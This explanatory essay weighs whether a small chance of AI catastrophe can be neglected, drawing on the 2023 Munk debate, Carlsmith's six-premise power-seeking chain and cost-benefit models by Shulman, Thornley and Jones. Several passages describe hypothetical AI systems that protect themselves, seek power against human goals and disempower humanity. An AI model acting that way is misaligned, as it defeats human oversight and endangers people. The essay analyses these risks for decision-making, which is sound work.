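# Whether a small probability of AI catastrophe can be neglected, and whether a potential threat differs from an actual one

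## What is being claimed when AI risk is called too small to matter?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people dismiss the danger as too improbable or too hypothetical to act on, rather than as impossible. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a prominent public debate on the disagreement in Toronto on 22 June 2023, with the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

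Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, so it is hard to blame the disagreement on one side's ignorance of the technology. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four for The Hub, a Canadian publication, shortly before the debate.

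Tegmark described three routes to disaster. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that does not match human goals, much as people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of an obedient, superhuman system. Or the companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI might outcompete those that refuse, until humans were neither in control nor economically useful. Bengio put more weight on misuse and on self-preservation. Survival is useful for almost any goal, he argued, so a system built to achieve something may come to protect itself and control its surroundings. He did not claim to know when machines would overtake people, but he wanted work on protection to start whether it took three years or thirty.

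LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking for safe superhuman AI in 2023 was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, and engineers eventually made turbojets very safe. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than humans, run them in a closed computing environment, and increase their abilities step by step. He thought people would stop if safe versions proved impossible, as they had with nuclear-powered cars and rockets. Mitchell also answered "no", but for different reasons. She thought the systems of 2023 had no desires or agency of their own, and she saw no evidence that AI would replace human judgement in the near future. The only scenario she found plausible involved a malicious user, and she trusted layers of institutions and technology to stop such a person.

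Karl von Wendt reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) that before the speeches 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then apparently failed, and the organisers asked for the second vote by email. Von Wendt first gave the result as 61 to 39, but a reader later copied the final tally of 64 to 36 from the organisers' website. That tally fits the three-point swing to the opponents on the official results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net movement, and many more people may have switched in opposite directions. Von Wendt did not know how many people had answered the email,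 so the swing is weak evidence about who argued better.

By late 2026 the public argument had moved from whether AI is a threat toward how probable the threat is and how high it should rank. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates from 89 people after they attended a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent if AI development goes on unimpeded. People who choose to attend such a talk are not a representative sample of the public.

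### What the motion left open

The four debaters disagreed about both the facts and what they were debating. Griffiths told his guests that an existential risk covers the end of human civilisation and also damage so deep that civilisation never regains its course. Tegmark's future of obsolete, powerless humans fits that wide definition. Bengio also counted the loss of control over our destiny, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. Mitchell spoke of something that would kill all of humanity. She also rejected the loss-of-control scenario when Griffiths raised it, but a listener who agreed with her about extinction could still have voted for the motion out of concern about losing control.

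The motion has no date in it either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who published an analysis a few days later, thought this did the debate a good deal of damage. If astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, he wrote, nobody would dispute calling it an "existential threat". Yet all four debaters spent time on how soon human-level AI might come and on whether language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would lead to it. As Byrnes read the debate, LeCun agreed with his opponents that human-level AI might be five to twenty years away, but he expected it to come from some other kind of system and to be safe. Mitchell, who also voted against the motion, did not expect human-level AI in the foreseeable future, so their votes rested on incompatible forecasts.

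Byrnes also noticed a confusion about prevention. Fires rarely spread through whole cities, so an outside observer can conclude that city-wide fire is a minor problem. The fire chief, whose crews and building codes keep it minor, thinks about it constantly. LeCun reasoned like the observer when he saw no existential threat because engineers would deal with it, while Tegmark and Bengio reasoned like the chief. Byrnes considered this a small part of the confusion on stage, but it matters a lot when judging whether a risk is too small to bother with, because the risk may be small only if people work to prevent it.

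Byrnes complained that all four debaters, and Griffiths too, kept moving from whether the threat exists to what governments should do about it. He also objected that Mitchell's point about extinction talk distracting from present harms is a claim about priorities. Byrnes openly sided with the motion, but his complaints seem fair given its wording. Someone deciding whether to neglect the risk has less reason to keep these questions apart, since neglect is about what one does.

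### Probability, expected value and risk reduction

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An *existential risk* is the possibility of an existential catastrophe, with some probability attached. The probability has to be there. If every human being jumped off a cliff at the same moment, humanity would end, and nobody campaigns against it, because it is not going to happen. (The example is Byrnes's, from a later exchange about LeCun's position.)

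Nobody can get the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, because we know of no earlier civilisation that built superhuman machines. The probability is a *credence*, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim is as confident of it as of randomly drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Two people with different evidence can hold different credences without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. But each person's credences must still follow the rules of probability, so someone who gives a catastrophe 0.1 must give its absence 0.9.

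It is also easy to lose track of which claim a credence is about. Von Wendt's table of the debaters' views at first listed 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's probability for existential risk. A commenter, evidently Bengio, replied that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. The probability of a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI is the probability of such an AI multiplied by the probability that it leads to catastrophe once it exists. With invented figures of 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the result is 0.05.

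The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing this year, and a failure would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives. This figure is only for comparing gambles, not for predicting the death toll, which will be either 0 or 1,000. Philosophers dispute whether it is a good guide when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, for example, a tiny chance of a vast payoff seems to oblige someone to accept an absurd demand.

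The 1 in 100 is the dam's *baseline risk*, the probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything further. A *risk reduction* is the amount by which a particular action lowers the baseline risk. New floodgates that cut the chance of failure to 1 in 200 reduce it by 0.005, which saves five lives in expectation. A coat of sealant that cuts it from 100 in 10,000 to 99 in 10,000 saves a tenth of a life in expectation. A second dam, above a town of the same size, might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all of it due to a faulty valve. Replacing the valve would save one life in expectation, ten times as much as the sealant, even though the second dam has the lower baseline risk.

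An action that lowers the probability of a loss $L$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$ has an expected benefit of $(p_0 - p_1)L$, before subtracting the action's cost. Since $p_1$ cannot fall below zero, the benefit can never exceed $p_0 L$. The sceptic's argument has force because if the baseline risk $p_0$ is close to zero, so is every possible reduction of it, and only a very large $L$ could make up for that. A high baseline risk, however, does not show that anyone knows how to lower it.

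The baseline risk depends on what counts as "further". Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 in 5 chance of ending in catastrophe if developers do no safety work, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if they do everything LeCun expects of them. LeCun could then call the risk negligible and Bengio could call it grave while agreeing on both numbers. They would still differ on whether the safety work will happen anyway, as part of ordinary engineering, or only if worried people insist on it. LeCun told The Hub that he had a possible design for safe AI, but that nobody had built it and he did not know whether it would work. His low figure depends on that design, or another one, working. The Harvard survey is clearer on this point than the Munk motion because its question concerned *unimpeded* development, which is at least close to a baseline.

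### Four claims and three kinds of neglect

"It is too unlikely" can express at least four different claims, and an argument that defeats one of them may leave the others standing.

Calling AI risk too small to matter can mean that its probability is practically zero. In von Wendt's table, LeCun puts the danger on a par with being wiped out by an asteroid, and Mitchell calls it negligible. This is an empirical claim, to be tested against the evidence on how probable an AI catastrophe is. It is hard to defend because it requires grounds for confidence that machines will never have the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or that they will be harmless if they do. The defence also has to cover misuse and gradual loss of control, as well as rebellion.

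A more modest sceptic accepts that AI catastrophe has some probability but holds that it is too low to justify action. Two people who both put the probability at 1 in 10,000 can still disagree about whether to act, because that also depends on how bad the outcome would be, what the proposed action would cost and how much it would reduce the risk. Some philosophers go further and defend a cut-off below which a probability should be ignored, however high the stakes. This raises the separate question of whether it can be rational to treat a small probability as zero.

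Another claim is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown. People often treat this as a reason to dismiss the risk, but it leaves open what to do when nobody knows the probability. According to Video Highlight's summary, Mitchell told the audience that fears of extinction were speculation without scientific evidence. Byrnes answered with an analogy. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships drawing closer each year, no validated model would give the probability that the aliens will wipe us out, but it would still be wrong to call that probability "obviously negligible". The analogy shows that the lack of a model is no reason to assign a low probability. It is less helpful for AI in particular, because ships seen through a telescope are evidence of something that already exists, and Mitchell disputes that there is comparable evidence for AI.

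Finally, someone may mean that the danger does not exist yet. LeCun made this point with his turbojet comparison, and Bengio granted part of it: he did not think that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was dangerous by itself. In 2023, both sides were talking about a *potential threat*, the possibility that a source of harm will come to exist, as opposed to an *actual threat*, a source of harm known to exist already. This distinction is separate from probability, since a person can be nearly certain that a dangerous system will arrive and still hold that there is nothing to be done about it today. The view raises the questions of whether a threat of a threat is less than an actual threat, and whether action should wait until the danger is actual.

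"Neglect" can also mean different things. It can mean doing nothing, with no money, research or rules. Of the four claims, only the claim that the probability is practically zero directly supports this. LeCun himself did not neglect the risk in this sense, since he said he had given a lot of thought to designing AI for safety and expected the engineering to be arduous. Neglect can also mean doing little, such as paying for research while refusing anything that would slow the industry down. A low but real probability might justify this, since a cheap measure doesn't have to reduce the risk as much as an expensive one to be worth its cost. Opposing a drastic measure doesn't show that someone thinks the risk is small. Byrnes thought it was very large but was weakly against a ban, proposed at the time, on training the largest models.

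The third kind of neglect is ranking other problems above AI risk, and the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot settle that ranking alone. A donor who gives a tenth of her income to heart disease research cannot give the same money to AI safety. To defend her choice, she needs to compare what the money would achieve in each place. As with the two dams, how much the money would reduce each risk matters more than how large the risk is to begin with. That comparison belongs to a further question, whether harms that are already happening should come first. Even if she concedes that AI is as dangerous as Tegmark fears, she could still be right to give to heart disease research if nobody can tell her what an extra donation would do to make AI safer.

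## Is a threat of a threat less than an actual threat?

A potential threat is informally called a *threat of a threat*. The source of harm may lie in the future, like the AI systems that worried Bengio, or it may already exist without anyone knowing. If a farmer has found a landmine in his field, the mine is an actual threat to anyone who walks there, whether or not it ever goes off. If he has only heard that retreating soldiers may have laid mines, he faces a threat of a threat. Randall (2011), in *Harm, risk, and threat*, similarly distinguishes caution from precaution. Caution responds to demonstrated risks, while precaution also tries to prevent future harms that are "in some sense speculative".

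Some sceptics put AI on the speculative side of that line. The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* asks what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to go from "a purely hypothetical threat to a realistic threat" that deserves to be a global priority. Its writers accept that people could cause mass death by misusing less advanced AI. But they treat "hypothetical" as the opposite of "realistic", and a threat can be both.

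### A single decision

Suppose a company is about to switch on a new AI system. Its engineers give a 10 percent chance that the system is dangerous, and a 20 percent chance of disaster if it is. A safe system can't cause the disaster at all. The two probabilities multiply, just as they did for a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{dangerous}) \times P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{dangerous}) = 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$$

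Now suppose a rival company has a system that its engineers know to be dangerous, with a 2 percent chance of disaster. Imagine a thousand companies in each position. About 100 companies in the first group have a dangerous system, compared with all 1,000 in the second, but about 20 in each group suffer a disaster because of it. If the disasters are equally bad and each company must decide today with what it knows, the two risks deserve the same weight.

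Actual threats have "ifs" in them, just as the first risk does, though its two "ifs" may make it feel flimsier. The farmer's landmine does harm only if someone treads on it and the fuse still works. Calling a threat actual sets the first probability in the chain to one but leaves the others uncertain, so an actual threat can still be tiny. For example, an unexploded wartime bomb at the bottom of a deep lake is an actual threat, but hardly anyone needs to worry about it.

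The sceptic is right that a potential threat is less than the same threat would be if it were actual. If the first company's engineers confirm that their system is dangerous, the chance of disaster rises from 2 percent to 20 percent, and they should be ten times as worried. But the 2 percent already accounts for their doubt about whether the danger exists, because it is 20 percent multiplied by the 10 percent chance that the system is dangerous. Reducing it again because the threat is hypothetical counts the same doubt twice.

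### Twenty years of exposure

The two kinds of threat come apart when people live with them for a long time. Compare a known risk of disaster of 1 percent a year with a 10 percent chance that the yearly risk is 10 percent, and is otherwise zero. In the first year both come to 1 percent. Over twenty years the chances of at least one disaster are

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 9\%.$$

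After fifty years the known risk has reached about 39 percent, while the uncertain one can never pass 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that there was never any danger. If the disaster could recur, like a flood, the expected number of disasters over twenty years would be 0.2 in both cases, but under the uncertain threat they would all occur in the scenarios where the danger is real. Humanity can only go extinct once, so this concentration lowers the total probability of extinction.

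Years without a catastrophe are also evidence about whether the danger is real. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent credence that it is real and thinks that, if so, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent a year. After twenty years without one, that credence should fall to about 1.3 percent, which makes the risk for the next year about 0.13 percent. Someone who already knew that the risk was 1 percent a year would learn nothing from those twenty years, and her estimate would stay at 1 percent. The first person's lower estimate assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year. AI developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, and a decade without a catastrophe from weak systems is weaker evidence about strong ones.

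Bad news has the opposite effect. A near miss that could only have happened if the danger were real would raise the uncertain yearly risk from 1 percent to 10 percent, but it would not change the known risk.

If a threat is uncertain, people may be able to find out that it doesn't exist. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the danger is real, and a reliable test can show whether it is. If people can remove the danger whenever the test finds it, the twenty-year risk falls from 9 percent to zero. Such a test would be no use for a known risk, because people already know the danger exists. So a potential threat may deserve more money for investigation than an actual threat that is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, though the value of the information depends on whether it arrives in time to use.

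### A chain of six premises

Estimates of AI risk often have more than two links. The best-known chain is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in April 2021 while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He gave a credence to each of six claims about the years up to 2070, each time supposing that the earlier claims were true.

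| Claim | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
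| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth claims, at 40 percent each, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected the goals of such systems to be hard to control, but he thought that half a century of work, and training that penalises any visible grab for power, might help a great deal. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and very far from the end of human control. He also thought that a world that had already let things get that bad would be in serious trouble.

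In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he did not publish new figures for the separate claims. Both estimates are historical, since they predate ChatGPT.

The table also shows that a potential threat can become actual by degrees. With Carlsmith's numbers, someone who learns that the first claim has come true should raise the probability of catastrophe from about 5 to about 8 percent. It reaches about 25 percent if the second and third also come true, and 38 percent after the trillion dollars of damage. Each step only raises the probability, though people could argue about which one turns the hypothetical threat into a realistic one.

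### How long chains mislead

A chain leaves out every route to disaster that doesn't pass through all of its links, which is why Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also set aside catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong humans. Tegmark described three routes before the Munk debate, and only the first, in which an AI pursues a goal that doesn't match ours, looks much like this chain.

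Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another omission. She contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds without any AI system needing to seize control. If a second, independent route to disaster also had a 5 percent chance, the total chance would be almost 10 percent.

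The number of steps in an argument can also distort the estimate. People hesitate to put more than about 90 percent on any claim about the future, even an obvious one, and ten claims at 90 percent multiply to only 35 percent. A sceptic can therefore lower almost any forecast by splitting it into more steps, and an alarmed person can raise it by combining several doubtful steps into one. John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise covers most of Carlsmith's list, and a reader could easily accept it without noticing how much it includes. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by redoing his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms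 of the original six.

A subtler problem is correlation. Multiplying is correct only if each credence really does suppose that the earlier claims are true, and people find that hard to do. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that two safeguards stand between it and disaster. Each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time if control is easy and 90 percent of the time if it is hard. Taken alone, each has a 50 percent chance of failing, so a careless forecaster multiplies and gets 25 percent for both. The right answer is

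$$0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 41\%,$$

because once the first safeguard has failed, control is probably hard and the second will probably fail as well. Correlation can also pull the other way. A first failure might frighten people into strengthening the second safeguard, and then 25 percent would be too high. Carlsmith thought this kind of correction quite plausible, with product recalls, new laws or even international bans following a bad enough accident.

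He acknowledged that this made his estimate unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the six steps in the chain, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. The chain is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for its final figure.

A single figure can also hide how the risk is distributed. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, used an online survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions were modelled on Carlsmith's chain but assumed that human-level AI had already arrived. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. The essay then simulated 5,000 worlds, each time picking one person's answer to each question at random and multiplying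 the answers together. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the simulated worlds and 50 percent or more in about 5 percent of them.

The lopsidedness comes from multiplication. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and a very high answer elsewhere can't offset it, since even 100 percent leaves the product unchanged. The essay's headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the simulations (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), which is very sensitive to low values. For two equally likely worlds with risks of 0.1 percent and 40 percent, the geometric mean is 2 percent. But someone who doesn't know which world she is in faces a 20 percent chance of disaster, which is the ordinary average.

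The 1.6 percent is therefore the wrong number to use for a single decision. The ordinary average of the simulations stayed at perhaps 15 percent, near the survey's starting figure, so the essay has not shown that catastrophe is ten times less likely than people thought. Its author concedes that it is debatable whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds, and says that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The method draws each answer from a different person, which ignores that someone who is pessimistic about controlling AI at one step is probably pessimistic at the next.

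The shape of the distribution is still useful. It resembles the uncertain risk in the twenty-year comparison, with a good chance that there is little to fear and a small chance that things are very bad. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* therefore argues for spending much more money on finding out which kind of world we live in, and for having a separate strategy ready for each. It doesn't treat even 1.6 percent as negligible, and compares it to a doctor's warning that donating bone marrow to a stranger carries a 1.6 percent chance of death.

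### How people treat layered risks

Experiments show that people often don't follow the multiplication rule even when they know all the probabilities. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) offered students at the University of British Columbia bets on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns, with ten balls in each. The first urn held five red and five black balls. The second held an unknown mixture. For the third, the experimenter drew a ticket numbered from 0 to 10 to decide how many balls would be red. The fourth held either ten red or ten black balls, with equal chances. With the first, third and fourth urns, a bet on either colour has a 50 percent chance of winning. The students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

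In the round with a $20 prize (Canadian), the average price was $8.37 for the plain urn, $7.74 for the all-or-nothing urn, $7.25 for the urn set by the ticket and $6.66 for the unknown urn. Across both rounds, only 23 of the 142 participants gave the three 50 percent bets the same price, and 22 of those 23 gave the unknown urn that price too. Of the other 119, only six priced the plain urn and the unknown urn equally.

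The people who multiplied the probabilities correctly were nearly always the ones who didn't mind *ambiguity*, the technical name for unknown probabilities. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that disliking ambiguity is an arithmetic mistake. If it were, anyone who treated a vague threat differently from a precise one with the same overall probability would be multiplying incorrectly.

Later experiments count against this. *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a much weaker link between attitudes to ambiguity and to layered risk among students in France. Most of those who were neutral about ambiguity did not treat layered and plain risks alike, and almost a quarter of those who did treat them alike still cared about ambiguity. Everyone in the latter group came from an elite engineering school, so innumeracy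 is a poor explanation.

Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, taught one group of people how to reduce a layered lottery to a simple one, and taught a control group the basics of a foreign language. The probability lesson removed nearly all of the first group's dislike of layered risks, but that group still disliked ambiguity about as much as the control group did. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Economic Rationality*, likewise found that risk professionals are averse to ambiguity, and that their attitudes to ambiguity are unrelated to their attitudes to layered risks.

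The dislike of layered risks seems to be a mistake, since people mostly give it up once they understand the arithmetic. The dislike of unknown probabilities survives training and professional experience, which doesn't prove it rational but does make it harder to dismiss. The layers of AI risk involve unknown probabilities, because no random process with known odds determines how dangerous AI will be. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) suggests that this difference matters. Most of its participants, who included policy makers as well as students, handled simple layered risks correctly when the probabilities were objective, and the link between attitudes to layers and to ambiguity was much stronger when the second layer was subjective.

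All of these experiments are about winning money, so their results may not carry over to disasters. Someone who pays less for a layered chance of a prize because she dislikes layers should, if anything, pay more to remove a layered chance of a loss. That would make a threat of a threat look worse than a plain threat of the same size, which is the opposite of what the sceptic needs. The effect may also be slight when probabilities are small. When the chance of winning €50 was 1 in 12, the students in Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment valued layered bets at most €0.66 below the plain one on average, compared with up to €3.02 below when the chance was 11 in 12.

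### Whether being at risk is itself a harm

So far, a risk has mattered only because of the disaster it might cause. Some philosophers and lawyers think that exposing people to a risk harms them even if they end up unhurt. If they are right, an actual threat may be bad in a way that a merely potential one is not.

Bowen's *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (2022) discusses a woman, Shooter, who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, Target. The gun doesn't fire, and Shooter never does it again. Nearly everyone agrees that she did something seriously wrong. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein defends one explanation, that Target wanted not to be at risk and that frustrating people's desires harms them. Another explanation is that Shooter interfered with Target's autonomy. Bowen rejects both. On the account of harm he uses, an event harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than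 she would otherwise have been, and he argues that pure exposure to risk does this rarely, if ever. He still thinks that imposing risks matters morally, but the explanation must be something other than harm.

Suppose, though, that he is wrong, and that Shooter picked her gun at random from a pile of one real gun and nine toys. If Target is at risk only when the gun is real, she suffers the harm of exposure one time in ten, whereas a housemate with a real revolver would inflict it every time. An actual threat would then be somewhat worse than a potential threat with the same chance of killing her. If being at risk depends on the evidence instead, a gun that might be real is enough, and the difference disappears. Even if the difference exists, it could hardly decide what to do about extinction, because waking up unharmed after being in danger is so much better than not waking up.

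## How probable must a catastrophe be before prevention is worth its cost?

Prevention is worth its cost $C$ when the risk reduction multiplied by the loss is greater than $C$. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ again standing for the risk before and after the action, and $L$ for the loss, this means

$$(p_0 - p_1)L > C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p_0 - p_1 > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Prevention breaks even when it reduces the probability of catastrophe by $C/L$, the cost of prevention divided by the loss from the catastrophe. This rule sets no minimum for the baseline risk $p_0$. An action that removes a fraction $f$ of that risk is worth its cost when $p_0 > C/(fL)$, so a cheap and effective measure can be worthwhile against a very improbable disaster.

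Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, and an alarm would cut that risk by a tenth. Counting only the house, the alarm is worth at most $30. If the chance of fire is only 1 in 10,000, it is worth at most $3.

### Counting only living Americans

Applying the rule to deaths requires putting a monetary value on preventing them. Governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the value they place on a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death averted. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate such payments from surveys, from purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. Because the figure is based on small changes in risk, it doesn't imply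 that anyone would or should agree to die for $11.8 million.

The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use these figures and a US population of 330 million. Agencies raise the value as prices and incomes grow, so the 2021 figure probably understates today's. At $11.8 million each, the deaths of all Americans now alive would be a loss of about $3,900 trillion, which gives these values for a reduction in the risk of extinction:

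| Risk reduction | At $7 million a life | At $11.8 million | At $16.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $231 billion | $389 billion | $545 billion |
| 1 in a million | $2.3 billion | $3.9 billion | $5.4 billion |

For comparison, 1 percent of yearly US output is a little over $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. The values in the table assume that the deaths would happen now. If they happened in ten years, discounting at 3 percent a year would lower the $389 billion to about $290 billion, and 7 percent would lower it to about $198 billion.

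A reduction of 1 in 10,000 could mean cutting a 2 percent risk to 1.99 percent, or cutting a risk of 1 in 10,000 to zero. Someone who thinks the baseline risk is 1 in a million therefore can't justify spending more than $3.9 billion, even to eliminate it. A programme costing $10 billion, Shulman and Thornley's upper figure for a decade of American work on AI safety and governance, breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 390,000. The baseline risk must then be at least 1 in 39,000 if the programme would remove a tenth of it, or at least 1 in 3,900 if it would remove a hundredth.

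### A ten-year programme

Shulman and Thornley applied the rule to measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. These include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. They project that together the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and claim that they would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

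Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one, so the programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at once and that the benefits arrive ten years later. Discounting at 7 percent leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive, so the programme still passes a cost-benefit test.

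Prevention is easily worth its cost under less cautious assumptions. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. Some medical analysts use a lower valuation, based on years of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, the benefit under the cautious assumptions is $412 billion, barely more than the cost, and at $50,000 it is less than the cost.

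The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it seems modest. If the true figure were half as large, the programme would fail a cost-benefit test on their cautious assumptions. Most of the money would also go to preventing pandemics, so even if the whole programme is worth its cost, the AI part may not be. On the cautious assumptions, and counting only living Americans, $10 billion of AI work would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 52,000 to justify its cost.

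Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They think a government that treated the non-existence of future people as an overwhelming loss would have to impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this. Leaving out foreigners also makes the benefits look smaller. On their cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost.

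### When the risk is large

If the risk is large, multiplying it by the value of a statistical life gives sums that nobody could pay. By this calculation, removing a 10 percent risk of death would be worth $1.18 million to each American, which adds up to about twelve years of the country's output. The value of a statistical life is a rate that economists measure using risks of around 1 in 10,000, where the payments are small compared with people's incomes. As people pay more, they have less left to live on, so each further dollar reduces their wellbeing by more.

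Models of economic growth correct for this with a *utility function*, which relates wellbeing to consumption and flattens as consumption rises. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a common version in which giving up a share $x$ of a year's consumption costs $x/(1-x)$ instead of $x$. He values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times a year's consumption. The most she would give up this year to remove a risk $\delta$ of death then satisfies

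$$\frac{x}{1-x} = 180\,\delta.$$

| Risk removed | Payment at a fixed rate, as a share of one year's consumption | Payment with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 180% | 64% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,800% | 95% |

The correction makes almost no difference for the small reductions valued above. It begins to matter for reductions of about 1 in 1,000, though it would be smaller for someone who could spread the payment over several years.

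### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He admits that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. But he reasons that if people will accept such losses to avoid a 0.3 percent risk, they should accept substantial losses to avoid a risk of similar size from AI.

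In his model, society chooses what share of its income to spend on AI safety over ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The baseline risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The calculation uses a value of $10 million per life and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

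The best share of GDP to spend on prevention depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving either the baseline risk or the value of a life lowers it to 8.3 percent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9 percent. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including baseline risks from 0 to 2 percent. The average share was 8.1 percent, but in a third of the simulations the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

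These shares look much too high given Jones's own inputs. He calculates that removing all the avoidable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years totals 158 percent of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The equations seem to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one year.

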